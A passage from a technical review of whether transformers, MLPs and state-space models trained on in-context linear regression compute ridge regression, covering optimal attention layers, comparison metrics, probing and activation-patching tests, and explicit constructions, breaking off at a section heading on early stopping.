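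For task vectors with variance 1, the formula in the proof gives η = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²). If XᵀX equaled nI, the resulting weights would be the ridge weights for λ = d + 1 + σ², far above the correct value of σ². The extra shrinkage reduces the error from overshooting in directions where XᵀX has large eigenvalues. A heavily shrunk prediction may therefore reflect the limits of the layer rather than the noise in the labels.

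Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear labels with the outputs of random nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights. The best layer still performs one gradient step for linear regression, perhaps with a different step size. A gradient step in a trained linear layer is therefore mostly evidence about what the layer can represent, and only weak evidence about whether the task was linear.

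Standard transformers use softmax attention, and He and colleagues found that a single layer of it ends up in nearly the same place if it has at least two heads. In their trained networks, each head computes an average of the labels, with weights proportional to exp(ω xᵢ·x). With two heads, ω is about 0.13 in one and −0.13 in the other, and the network subtracts the second average from the first. For small z, exp(z) is close to 1 + z, so the constant parts cancel. The result is approximately

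(η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·x,

where x̄ is the average input. This is a gradient step on inputs with their mean removed, which the researchers call debiased gradient descent. Their theory gives an optimal η of 0.88 for this experiment, and the trained weights imply 0.89. Networks with three or four heads learned almost the same predictor.

A single softmax head has no second head to cancel the constant part. It settled on ω ≈ 0.52 and computed a smoothed average of the labels of nearby inputs, which was less accurate. Softmax does have an advantage over linear attention because its normalised weights adjust automatically to the number of examples. As prompts grew beyond the 40 examples used in training, the error of the softmax networks kept falling, but the error of linear attention rose.

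He et al. describe the multi-head layer as nearly Bayes-optimal up to a constant factor. For large problems with noisy labels, they prove a bound on the ratio of its error to ridge regression's. With the noise level and the ratio of examples to dimensions from their experiment, the bound is about 2.1. But both errors include the noise in the query's label. Without that noise, the expected squared error is about 0.14 for the best gradient step and 0.014 for ridge. The layer's error is then about ten times ridge's, even on prompts with eight examples per dimension.

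### Correlated inputs

Correlated inputs separate the methods more clearly. The derivation of ridge regression as the posterior mean holds for any inputs, since the inputs alone carry no information about w. If the task vector is still isotropic, ridge with λ = σ²/τ² therefore remains Bayes-optimal however the inputs are correlated. The best single layer of linear attention, however, depends on the correlations.

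In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Ahn, Cheng and colleagues worked out this change for noiseless labels. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, with eigenvalues v₁, …, v_d. These are the variances of the inputs along the eigenvectors of Σ. Along eigenvector i, the optimal layer divides Xᵀy by

(n + 1)vᵢ + (v₁ + … + v_d).

This is preconditioned gradient descent, a gradient step with a different step size in each direction. If every variance is 1, the divisor becomes n + d + 1 and the step is the plain gradient step from the isotropic case.

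With ten examples and two directions of variance 4 and 0.25, the divisors are 48.25 and 7. On average, the layer recovers 83% of the task vector's component along the first direction and 36% along the second. A plain gradient step that divides by 48.25 in both directions would recover only 5% of the second. OLS recovers both exactly because it uses the prompt's own XᵀX, whereas the preconditioned step uses typical values stored in the layer's weights during training.

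Mahankali and colleagues proved a similar result with the preconditioner Σ⁻¹, but they also gave the task vector the covariance Σ⁻¹, so a change of coordinates makes the problem isotropic again. This shortens the proof, but ridge with a single λ is no longer optimal in the original coordinates, so Ahn and colleagues' version is better for comparisons with ridge.

The softmax layer of He and colleagues again behaved much like the linear one. They trained two heads on 5-dimensional inputs in which neighbouring coordinates had a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halved with each further step. The matrix that compares the query with the examples was no longer a multiple of the identity. It also differed from Σ⁻¹, which for these inputs is zero except on the diagonal and right next to it, whereas the trained matrix had small entries further out. The formula of Ahn and colleagues gives such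 entries once it includes a term for noise. He and colleagues conjecture that the layer learns the matrix given by this formula, but they have not proved it.

A network can store a preconditioner only if the covariance is the same in every prompt. Bordelon and colleagues studied stacks of identical linear attention layers, which perform one gradient step per layer. With isotropic inputs, depth helps only on prompts of limited length. When the number of examples equals the number of dimensions, a single layer leaves about half the error of always guessing zero, while a very deep stack can remove nearly all of it. On very long prompts, one layer is enough for both isotropic inputs and correlated inputs with a fixed covariance, although the stored preconditioner stops working well when the covariance changes.

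When the covariance was rotated at random for each prompt, no single preconditioner suited every prompt. Deeper networks did better even with unlimited examples, because the extra steps let them adapt to each prompt's covariance. These prompts are a harder test of whether a network performs the matrix inversion in the ridge formula.

The Gaussian task vector also reduces the need for depth. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, compared shallow and deep linear attention networks that could pass the same total amount of information from the examples to the query. On long isotropic prompts with Gaussian task vectors, several layers could not outperform one. Additional layers help when early results change what the network should measure next. In Gaussian regression, early results never change this, because the remaining uncertainty about w depends on the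 inputs and the noise level but not on the labels.

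## Comparing a network's predictions with the ridge formula

Most studies of in-context regression report one average error for the network and another for a reference formula. These averages can match even when the predictions differ. In the earlier example, with the prompt (2, 1) → 5, the query (1, 1) and σ² = τ² = 1, OLS predicts 3 and ridge predicts 2.5. A predictor that answers 2 has the same expected error as OLS, although the two answers differ by 1.

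The Bayes-optimal predictor is an exception, because only its own predictions reach its average error on the training distribution. In practice, though, researchers estimate average errors from a limited number of test prompts, and a real difference can get lost. Write f for the network's prediction, r for ridge's and y for the label. Then

(f − y)² − (r − y)² = (f − r)² + 2(f − r)(r − y).

When ridge is optimal, the last term averages to zero over the whole distribution, but not over a finite test set. Suppose the network typically differs from ridge by 0.05 and ridge typically misses the label by 0.5. The true gap between their average errors is then 0.0025. With 256 test prompts, the last term adds random variation of about 0.003, enough to hide the gap or reverse its sign. Comparing f with r directly avoids this term because the comparison doesn't use the label.

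### Prediction difference and weight difference

Akyürek and colleagues used two measures that compare predictors without the labels. The squared prediction difference between predictors A and B is

SPD(A, B) = E (A(D)(x) − B(D)(x))²,

averaged over random sets of examples D and random queries x. The implicit weight difference compares the weight vectors behind the predictions. Ridge and OLS give their weights directly, but a network only outputs a number for each query, so the researchers have to recover its implied weights:

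1. Fix one set of examples.
2. Draw many new queries, well over one per input dimension.
3. Run the network once per query, always with the same examples, and record its answers.
4. Fit a weight vector to those answers by least squares.
5. Compute the squared distance from this vector to the reference weights, and average it over many sets of examples.

Suppose that, after the example (2, 1) → 5, a network predicts 1.7 for the query (1, 0), 0.8 for (0, 1) and 2.6 for (1, 1). The least-squares fit to these predictions has weights (1.73, 0.83). Their squared distance is 0.004 from the ridge weights for λ = 1, which are (1.67, 0.83), and 0.10 from the OLS weights, (2, 1).

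We can split the network's prediction into its best linear fit and a remainder. For isotropic queries with variance 1, the network's SPD from any linear predictor equals the weight difference plus the mean square of the remainder. Ridge predictions are always linear in the query, so any curvature in the network's predictions is a departure from ridge, and the weight difference alone misses it. Akyürek and colleagues checked for curvature and found that a linear fit described their network less well on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions.

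In one dimension, a researcher can plot the network's predictions. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* does this for a linear attention network, using 50 fixed examples and 100 evenly spaced queries between −3 and 3, and the predictions lie close to the OLS line. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) uses the same kind of plot for masked linear attention. But 50 examples are a lot for fitting a straight line, so ridge with a modest λ would look almost the same as OLS.

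Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, instead used cosine similarity to compare both the implied weights and the errors along a prompt. Cosine similarity depends only on direction. With a single example, ridge weights are a shorter multiple of the OLS weights, so their similarity is 1 whatever λ is. Errors can have high similarity because both methods make the same unavoidable mistakes. With 10 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, OLS has an expected squared error of 10. If another predictor's answers differ from OLS's by a root mean square of 1, and the differences are unrelated to the OLS errors, the similarity is still about 0.95.

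Identical predictions can come from different posterior distributions over the task vector. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* gives the example (1, 1) → 1 under two priors, a Gaussian and one that favours weights at or near zero. Both give a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5), so both predict 0 for the query (1, −1). But the Gaussian prior implies a single peak around 0, while the other implies two separate peaks. This prompt is unusually symmetric. The two means would differ on most others, so comparing predictions and averaging over random prompts would usually reveal the difference.

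For networks that output a probability distribution, the same study also examines uncertainty. The researchers extend a prompt with labels sampled from the network's own predictions, then fit a regression to the completed sequence. Each repetition gives one plausible task vector, and the spread of these vectors can be compared with ridge's posterior covariance.

### The match to OLS and to the optimal λ

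For their main experiments, Akyürek and colleagues used 8-dimensional inputs, prompts with 40 pairs, and unit variance for both inputs and task vectors. They searched over depths, widths and numbers of attention heads, and settled on a transformer with 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and 4 heads. They trained it for 500,000 steps.

On noiseless prompts, the network's predictions were closer to those of OLS than to those of ridge, one gradient step on all the examples, one pass of gradient descent through the examples one at a time, or either of two nearest-neighbour rules. The squared difference between OLS and the network, divided by the number of dimensions, was below 0.01 at almost every prompt length, for both predictions and weights. The nearest-neighbour rules matched the network especially poorly.

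A normalised difference of 0.01 means the predictions differ by about 10% of a label's standard deviation. Ridge with a small λ would also pass this threshold. With 4 examples in 8 dimensions, ridge with λ = 0.1 differs from OLS by less than 0.003 on the same measure. The stronger evidence is that OLS fitted better than the rivals.

The match also held with fewer than 8 examples, where OLS picks the shortest weight vector that fits. With noiseless examples, this vector is the posterior mean under an isotropic Gaussian prior, but *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Ahuja, Panwar and Goyal, 2023) describes a prior that leads to a different one. If the prior variances are 1 and 1/4, the posterior mean after the noiseless example (1, 1) → 1 is (0.8, 0.2) instead of (0.5, 0.5). Both vectors fit the example exactly, but they predict 0.6 and 0 for the query (1, −1). Short prompts can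 therefore show which of the many possible solutions a network's predictions match.

Akyürek and colleagues then added label noise and varied both σ² and τ². For each combination, they compared the network with ridge at several values of λ, using only prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. The network always matched ridge most closely at the Bayes-optimal value, λ = σ²/τ², which is better evidence than the match to OLS alone.

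### Why shallow networks resembled ridge

The same researchers also varied the depth of the network, choosing the best width and number of heads for each depth. They trained these networks without label noise and again compared predictions on underdetermined prompts:

| Layers | Closest reference |
|---|---|
| 1 | one gradient step, but a poor match in absolute terms |
| 2–4 | ridge regression |
| 8 or more | OLS |

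Changing the hidden size had a similar effect. Networks became ridge-like at a hidden size of about 16 in 8 dimensions and 32 in 16 dimensions.

OLS is the optimal predictor when the labels have no noise, so the shallower networks' ridge-like predictions were not optimal. The deeper networks had the same training objective and came closer to OLS, so the shrinkage probably reflects the shallower networks' limited capacity. An approximate inversion of XᵀX tends to be least accurate along directions with small eigenvalues. If it recovers too little of the task vector there, the predictions will resemble ridge's. The optimal single linear attention layer that Mahankali and colleagues derived also shrinks its predictions heavily when the labels have no noise.

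Training shallow networks at several noise levels would test this explanation. If limited capacity causes the shrinkage, the best-fitting λ should stay above σ²/τ² when the noise is low. The one-layer result also shows why it is necessary to report the absolute distance between the network's predictions and the closest reference formula, since one formula will always be closest, even if none fits well.

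### Changing the kernel and the noise

A match to the right formula is more convincing if the network does not also match a similar but wrong one. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* reports this kind of control for kernel ridge regression, which predicts Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x), where K is the kernel. The researchers recovered the coefficients αᵢ, one per example, from the network's answers to 200 queries and compared them with the exact coefficients by cosine similarity.

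The training labels came from random functions generated with a Gaussian kernel, whose value falls smoothly as two inputs get farther apart. As a control, the researchers kept the network and the prompts but switched to the arc-cosine kernel in both the reference formula and the recovery of the coefficients. The similarity was much lower. The network's error also stayed close to the error of the Gaussian version and clearly different from that of the arc-cosine version. So the network had adapted to the kernel behind its training data, rather than just resembling kernel methods in general.

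The researchers also changed the label noise at test time while keeping the reference λ at the training noise variance, 0.0025. They divided the network's squared error on noiseless labels by the reference's. In the later layers, the ratio was generally close to 1, but above 1 when the test noise was low and below 1 when the noise was high.

The results suggest that the network shrinks its predictions slightly more than the fixed reference does, whatever the noise. This hurts when the labels are almost clean and helps when they are noisy. A network that adjusted its penalty to the noise in each prompt should do better than the reference in both cases. The researchers suggest that the limited number of layers causes the extra shrinkage, much as stopping an iterative method early would. They also caution that similar coefficients do not show which method produced them.

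### Multilayer perceptrons and state-space models

If transformers were the only networks to match ridge, the match might be informative about attention. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) tested this with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention and take the whole prompt as one long vector. They also trained transformers and MLP-Mixers, the latter of which alternate between combining information across positions and within each position.

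With 8 examples in 8 dimensions and a noise variance of 0.05, transformers, Mixers and plain MLPs all came close to the error of optimal ridge, given enough training computation. Transformers did slightly better when computation was limited. With longer prompts, the Mixers stayed close to the optimum, the transformers became somewhat less stable, and the plain MLPs failed to learn the task with more than 26 examples.

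Tong and Pehlevan compared only average errors, but their reference was Bayes-optimal for the test prompts. Apart from sampling error, a model's excess error over the reference therefore equals the mean squared difference between their predictions. So very different architectures make nearly the same predictions on short prompts, and agreement with ridge on those prompts is weak evidence about whether attention carries out a particular algorithm.

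State-space models read a prompt one token at a time and update a hidden state of fixed size. S4, an early model, uses the same update rule for every token, while Mamba's rule depends on the current token. In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) trained both models and a transformer, each with about 9.5 million parameters, on noiseless 20-dimensional prompts. The input variances differed by a factor of up to 400 between directions, which makes a single gradient step inaccurate. Mamba and the transformer closely matched least squares up to the training length of 40 examples, but S4 did much worse.

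Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*. An S4 layer outputs a sum of its past inputs with fixed coefficients, so it cannot multiply an example's label by its input, which even one gradient step requires. This argument applies only to a single layer, since a stack with nonlinear functions between layers is less restricted.

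They also proved what a simplified one-layer Mamba learns from N examples. It predicts

c Σ αᴺ⁻ʲ⁺¹ yⱼ (xⱼ·x), summed over j = 1, …, N, with α = 2^(−1/N),

where c is a constant. This resembles one gradient step, except that the earliest example counts about half as much as the latest. The researchers fixed this rate of decay before training, so the proof does not show that training would choose it.

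Unlike ridge, this predictor depends on the order of the examples. Given the examples (1, 0) → 2 and then (1, 1) → 1, it predicts 0.23 for the query (0, 1), but 0.16 if their order is reversed. Shuffling the examples is therefore a simple extra test of whether a network behaves like ridge.

Jiang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the layer's error, which they describe as comparable to the one for transformers. The limit falls in proportion to 1/N, but with 40 examples in 20 dimensions it still allows a squared error of 31.5, while always guessing zero gives 20. At that prompt length, we can learn almost nothing from the similar limits about whether the predictions are similar.

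Fu and colleagues found that transformers made errors more like those of methods that use all the examples at once. The errors of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input in order, were more like those of online gradient descent, which updates its weights after each example.

### Controls for a sound comparison

A convincing comparison includes alternative algorithms that are hard to distinguish from ridge. Nearest neighbours is easy to rule out, but OLS, ridge with half or twice the optimal λ, and OLS weights shrunk by a constant factor are harder. The researcher should also measure how far each alternative's predictions are from ridge's on the same prompts. If an alternative's squared difference from ridge is 0.003 and the network's is 0.01, the network's closeness to ridge does not rule out that alternative.

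Setting λ before looking at the network's predictions is also important. In Tong and Pehlevan's experiments, the task vectors had variance 1/8 in each direction, so a noise variance of 0.05 gives λ = 0.4, and λ does not need to be fitted. Choosing λ afterwards can hide the effects of limited capacity, as the shallow networks of Akyürek and colleagues illustrate. The best-fitting λ is still worth measuring separately, because its distance from σ²/τ² shows how much more the network shrinks its predictions than the noise justifies.

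Finally, a comparison should report results for short and long prompts separately. In 8 dimensions with unit prior variance and a noise variance of 0.25, the mean squared difference between OLS and optimal ridge is about 0.15 after 12 examples but only 0.0007 after 40. A network has to be extremely accurate before the longer prompts can show which of the two it follows. In a prompt with 40 pairs, only 7 of the 39 predictions made after at least one example are underdetermined, so an average over the whole prompt gives little weight to the cases where several solutions fit.

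## Looking for the ridge computation inside the network

A network can match ridge regression's predictions without following the same procedure, so researchers have also studied the computation inside networks. They have constructed weights that would make a transformer compute ridge regression, and they have searched the internal states of trained networks for the quantities in the ridge formula.

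### Inverting the matrix one example at a time

The difficult part of the ridge formula is the matrix inverse, since no layer of a transformer inverts matrices directly. Akyürek and colleagues get around this with the Sherman–Morrison formula, an identity from 1950. Let A be the matrix XᵀX + λI for the examples so far. A new example x adds xxᵀ to A, and the new inverse follows from the old one:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x)(A⁻¹x)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

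The only division is by a single number. Before the first example, A is λI and its inverse is simply I/λ.

For the prompt (2, 1) → 5 with λ = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with A⁻¹ = I.
2. Compute A⁻¹x = (2, 1).
3. Compute the divisor, 1 + xᵀA⁻¹x = 6.
4. Multiply A⁻¹x by its own transpose, which gives a matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and divide by 6.
5. Subtract the result from I. The new inverse has rows (1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 5/6).
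6. Multiply by Xᵀy = (10, 5) to get the ridge weights, (5/3, 5/6).

For a second example, (0, 1) → 1, the calculation starts from this inverse instead of I. The divisor is now 11/6, the new inverse has rows (3/11, −2/11) and (−2/11, 5/11), and Xᵀy becomes (10, 6). The resulting weights are (18/11, 10/11), the same as the ridge formula gives for both examples together.

Akyürek and colleagues prove their theorem for a single update. For some setting of its weights, a transformer outputs w′·x for the query x, where w′ = (λI + xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹xᵢyᵢ is the ridge solution for one example. The transformer needs a constant number of layers and, in d dimensions, hidden vectors with length of order d², because they have to hold d × d matrices. For one example, the solution simplifies to xᵢyᵢ/(λ + |xᵢ|²), so the matrices are needed only from the second example on. To handle more examples, the researchers stack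 further copies of the same layers, so the depth grows in proportion to the number of examples.

The proof builds the update from four operations, each of which fits in one layer: copying numbers between positions, multiplying matrices, dividing by a number, and adding linear combinations. Attention does the copying. Multiplication relies on the GeLU, a smooth function inside the feed-forward layers. For small a and b,

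ab ≈ √(π/2) · (GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)).

With a = b = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.0099 instead of 0.01. Division relies on layer normalisation. If the largest entries of a vector are c and −c, its standard deviation is proportional to |c|, so normalising the vector divides its small entries by |c|. This loses the sign of c, but the sign doesn't matter here because the Sherman–Morrison divisor is always at least 1.

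The networks Akyürek and colleagues trained cannot be following this recipe literally. The operations in the proof fill about 3d² + 5d entries of the hidden vector, which is roughly 230 for 8-dimensional inputs, but networks with hidden vectors of length 16 came to behave like ridge regression on such inputs. The recipe also takes several layers per example, while their main network had 16 layers for prompts with 40 examples. The researchers suggest that trained networks use their hidden states more efficiently than the recipe does.

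### Approximating the inverse by iteration

The transformer built by Bai and colleagues approximates gradient descent on the ridge objective instead of computing the exact inverse. It uses L + 1 layers for L steps, and the approximation errors add up only linearly in L. More layers bring the result as close to the ridge answer as desired, so the depth depends on the required accuracy, and the network does not need a separate update for each example. It replaces the softmax with a simpler function that sets negative attention scores to zero.

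*Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* keeps the softmax and works with the dual form of kernel ridge regression. The coefficients α solve (K + λI)α = y, where the matrix K holds the kernel values for all pairs of examples. Each round of the iteration corrects α by a multiple of the remaining error,

α ← α + η D⁻¹(y − (K + λI)α),

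where D is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of K. For a Gaussian kernel, the softmax produces D⁻¹K automatically. If the attention score for two inputs is minus their squared distance, divided by twice the squared kernel width, then its exponential is the kernel value, and the softmax divides each row by its sum. Feed-forward layers do the remaining arithmetic at each position.

The kernel regression proof uses 2L + 5 layers to run L rounds of its iterative method. With λ fixed, the depth that guarantees a given accuracy grows slightly faster than the number of examples. The trained 12-layer networks in the same study also needed more layers to approach the exact answer on longer prompts, which is consistent with this method but also with other iterative methods.

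### Whether training finds a closed form

Katsuyuki Hagiwara compared a closed-form construction with trained networks in two papers from 2026. The task is small enough to work through by hand, with one input variable, an intercept, and OLS instead of ridge. For a query u, the least-squares prediction is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the average input and label, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is the covariance of inputs and labels. Ridge with a penalty on the slope would only change V to V + λ/n.

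The construction in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* has two layers of linear attention and hidden vectors of length 4. The first layer subtracts the averages. At the query's position, the second layer outputs a vector with entries V, a tiny multiple of C(u − x̄), and the negatives of both. The standard deviation of this vector is almost exactly V/√2, so layer normalisation divides the tiny entries by V, up to a constant factor. This version is accurate only for long prompts, because the averages include the query. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* fixes this by masking the query when the layer computes the averages.

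For each version, Hagiwara trained ten networks of the same size on prompts with 50 examples. The training target was the exact OLS prediction, and a penalty pushed unneeded weights towards zero. If a trained network uses layer normalisation to divide by V, the reciprocal of the standard deviation at the query should correlate with 1/V across prompts. For each version, the correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten networks.

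Accuracy did not reliably predict which runs these were. In the unmasked version, two runs with test errors of 0.00072 and 0.00074 had correlations of 0.91 and 0.10, and the most accurate run had a correlation of 0.51. Networks of the same size, trained on the same task to similar accuracy, therefore seem to have learned different solutions.

Hagiwara analysed the most accurate masked run, which had a correlation of 0.97. The hidden state at the query supplied the part of the prediction that depends on u, as in the construction. The constant part came largely from the other 50 positions, and both contributions contained extra terms, such as multiples of ȳ/V, that cancelled in the sum. Hagiwara attributes these differences to the many settings of the attention weights that give the same output, and counts the run as an example of the construction. The evidence for the division by V is stronger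 than the evidence for the rest of the match.

Four gradient steps with a well-chosen step size had nearly the same test error as this network (0.000061 versus 0.000058). However, Hagiwara's construction needs three layers to implement even two gradient steps, and the trained network had only two layers.

### Reading Xᵀy and the weights with probes

Akyürek and colleagues looked for two quantities, the vector Xᵀy and the OLS weights, inside a network trained on 4-dimensional prompts. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each number of examples. The probe averages the hidden states over positions, with learned weights that are the same for every prompt, and passes the average through either a linear map or a small nonlinear network. The averaging weights show where in the prompt the information is. Comparing the linear and nonlinear probes shows whether the network stores that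 information linearly.

The probes could read Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12, the same order in which the ridge formula computes them. The nonlinear probe was more accurate for both, whereas the constructions store these quantities as plain entries of the hidden vector. With few examples, the probes read mostly from the position of the latest label. Once the prompt had at least as many examples as input dimensions, they read about equally from the later label positions.

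As a control, the researchers trained another network on prompts whose task vector was always (1, 1, 1, 1), then ran it on ordinary prompts. Probes on this network had much larger errors. It can solve its task by adding up the query's coordinates, so it doesn't need to keep the labels. The control shows that the information probed in the original network is there because that network learned to use the examples. It does not show whether the network itself computed the weights or the nonlinear probe did the last part of the calculation.

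The probes also did badly on the input layer, where each xᵢ and its label yᵢ are at different positions. A probe that first averages over positions cannot multiply every input by its own label, however simple the product is. The researchers take the failure as a sign that success in later layers is not trivial, but it shows only that attention has to bring the pairs together, which any regression method requires.

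Probes for the weights also need Xᵀy as a baseline, because it alone is a good estimate of w on long isotropic prompts. Without noise, the best multiple of Xᵀy leaves a fraction (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the variance of w unexplained. With 40 examples in 4 dimensions, this is 11%, so a probe that read only Xᵀy could explain 89% of the variance even if the network had not inverted a matrix. With 4 examples, it could explain only 44%, so success on short prompts is more informative.

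A network may also spread the weight over several neurons. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) describes a transformer trained on the smallest possible case, one dimension and one noiseless example, where the weight is y₁/x₁. Several neurons were correlated with the weight and encoded it nonlinearly, but none determined it alone.

The kernel regression study used probes for a different purpose, to read a prediction from every layer of its 12-layer networks. These probes were linear. From the predictions, the researchers recovered one coefficient per example, as they had done for the final output, and found that the coefficients came closer to the exact ones from layer to layer. They then tested whether the probes could be responsible for this trend:

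- They put the trained probes on a network with random weights.
- They trained new probes on the random network.
- They removed the probes from the trained network and applied its own final output layer to every earlier layer.

On the random networks, the similarity to the exact coefficients stayed near zero at every depth, and the error barely improved. With the trained network's own output layer, the predictions from the middle layers were noisier, but the trend was the same. The improvement must therefore come from the trained network, not the probes. These tests concern only predictions. The kernel regression paper points out that its coefficients were calculated from the network's answers, not observed in its hidden states, so the network may never represent them.

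### Readable but unused

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) give an example of a readable but unused quantity from another task with a closed-form answer. They trained 10-layer transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The answer can be computed by dividing N by Bᴰ, rounding down, and taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, the answer is 15. The networks answered 99.83% of new questions correctly.

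Linear probes found the steps of this formula at the position of the token for D. They explained nearly all the variance in Bᴰ in the earliest layer, and 96% of the variance in N/Bᴰ two layers later. But some of these quantities were almost as readable in untrained networks with random weights, so the probe results don't by themselves show that the network was working through the formula one step at a time. The same problem could arise when probing for regression, because a random network already mixes its inputs nonlinearly.

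To find out what the network used, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to the token for D. Blocking it in the first three layers reduced accuracy to 56%, while blocking it in the last six left accuracy at 99.75%. The output therefore depended on information that these positions took from the token in the early layers.

They then replaced that information instead of removing it, a method called activation patching. While the network processed one question, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the token for D with those from a second question. If these keys and values carried N/Bᴰ, the answer should have changed whenever the second question had a different N, B or D. The answer never changed when only N or only B differed, but when only D differed, the network gave the second question's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions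 were reading D from this token and did not use the quotient that the probes had found there.

Darade and Thorat did not fully analyse the output positions, so the network might still calculate the quotient there. They suggest that an unused copy could appear elsewhere because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a transformation that is useful at one position also runs at positions where nothing depends on its result.

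The same could happen in regression. A network might predict with the dual formula, using dot products between inputs, while ŵ happens to be readable from some of its hidden states. It could also use ŵ at one position and carry unused copies at others.

### Replacing the encoded quantity

Patching would be a stringent test for ridge regression because the formula gives the exact change to expect in the network's prediction. Suppose the network is processing the prompt (2, 1) → 5 with the query (1, 1) and λ = 1, so its prediction is 2.5. A researcher replaces one encoded quantity with its value from another prompt, (1, 1) → 6, for which Xᵀy is (6, 6), the ridge weights are (2, 2), and the prediction for the same query is 4.

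| Replaced quantity | Prediction if the network uses it as in the ridge formula |
|---|---|
| none | 2.5 |
| Xᵀy | 3 |
| ridge weights ŵ | 4 |

The middle value is the most informative. A network that computes ridge should combine the new Xᵀy with the inverse it computed from the original input, giving weights (0, 3) and a prediction of 3. Neither prompt's own answer is 3, so the network cannot produce it by switching from one prompt to the other. The result would also distinguish ridge from a single gradient step, whose prediction is a constant times Xᵀy·x. The replacement lowers Xᵀy·x from 15 to 12, so the gradient step's prediction would fall by a fifth, while ridge's would rise by a fifth.

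If the network first computes Xᵀy and then uses it to compute ŵ, replacing Xᵀy should also change the ŵ that a probe reads in later layers, from (5/3, 5/6) to (0, 3). That would connect the two probing results of Akyürek and colleagues, which so far show only that Xᵀy becomes readable before ŵ.

The replacement is difficult in practice. If the network encodes ŵ nonlinearly, a researcher cannot change it by adding a fixed direction for each coordinate. If there are copies of ŵ at several positions, the researcher has to replace all of them, and a replacement made too early may disappear when a later layer recomputes ŵ. Copying the whole hidden state from the other prompt avoids the encoding problem, but it also carries over everything else in that state. If the prediction does not change, the replacement may have missed the relevant copy, or the network may use the dual formula instead.

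Such a test also needs comparison interventions, since almost any large disturbance changes the output. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) used such comparisons to study arithmetic in language models. The researchers trained a linear probe to read a number, then pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction to make the encoded number larger. In the best range of layers, the output changed as expected in 73% of cases, far more often than when they only rescaled the hidden state. They also compared the probe's direction with a random one. In regression, the test can be stricter than a success rate, because a change Δ in the encoded weights should change the prediction by exactly Δ·x.

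*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) uses noiseless one-dimensional regression, y = wx, to develop four criteria, some correlational and some causal, for deciding whether a network uses an intermediate quantity such as w. The one-dimensional task is convenient for developing the method, but it does not test how a network handles a matrix inverse, because w is a single number that one example determines.

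Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, analysed the hidden states of a 16-layer network trained for 6-dimensional regression with noisy labels. Its training prompts used a finite list of task vectors. For each task on the list, they defined a direction in the hidden states as the average state on long prompts from that task minus the average over all tasks. On shorter prompts, the hidden state contained a mixture of these directions, with proportions close to the probability of each task given the examples.

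Weighing the tasks on a list is a different calculation from ridge regression. Yan and colleagues expect the network to rely on the ridge solution for tasks outside the list. They found that, when the training tasks were varied enough, the network handled these outside tasks using directions nearly perpendicular to those of the listed tasks. An intervention that tests the ridge formula in such a network would have to change the hidden states along these nearly perpendicular directions.

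## Telling the closed form from gradient descent and Newton's method

Many procedures can compute the answer that the ridge formula specifies. If they all run to completion, comparing their final outputs cannot tell them apart. If an iterative procedure stops early, its output differs from the ridge answer, though often only slightly.

### How ridge and gradient descent shrink the OLS solution

Consider gradient descent on the squared error from w = 0, with the factor 1/n absorbed into the step size η. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue s, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the OLS solution by 1 − ηs. After k steps, the weights contain the fraction

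1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ

of the OLS solution along that direction. For ridge, the fraction is s/(s + λ). With λ = 1, η = 0.2 and k = 5, the two compare as follows:

| Eigenvalue s | Ridge | Five gradient steps | λ that would make ridge match gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

Ridge regression and gradient descent both shrink the weak directions most. But gradient descent acts like ridge with almost no penalty in the strongest direction and nearly the full penalty in the weakest, so no single λ reproduces it.

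A researcher could read these fractions from a network's predictions. The inputs (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5) give XᵀX the eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.25. With the labels 2, 1 and 0.5, the OLS weights are (1, 1, 1), so the network's predictions for the queries (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) equal the fractions. Perpendicular inputs are rare in training, so it makes sense to repeat the measurement on random prompts, by recovering the implied weights and comparing them with the OLS weights along each eigenvector.

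This test cannot detect gradient descent on the ridge objective. There, each step also pulls the current weights towards zero, and the fraction after k steps is

s/(s + λ) · (1 − (1 − η(s + λ))ᵏ).

With the same λ and η, 20 steps give 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, the ridge values to two decimals.

### How close early stopping comes to ridge

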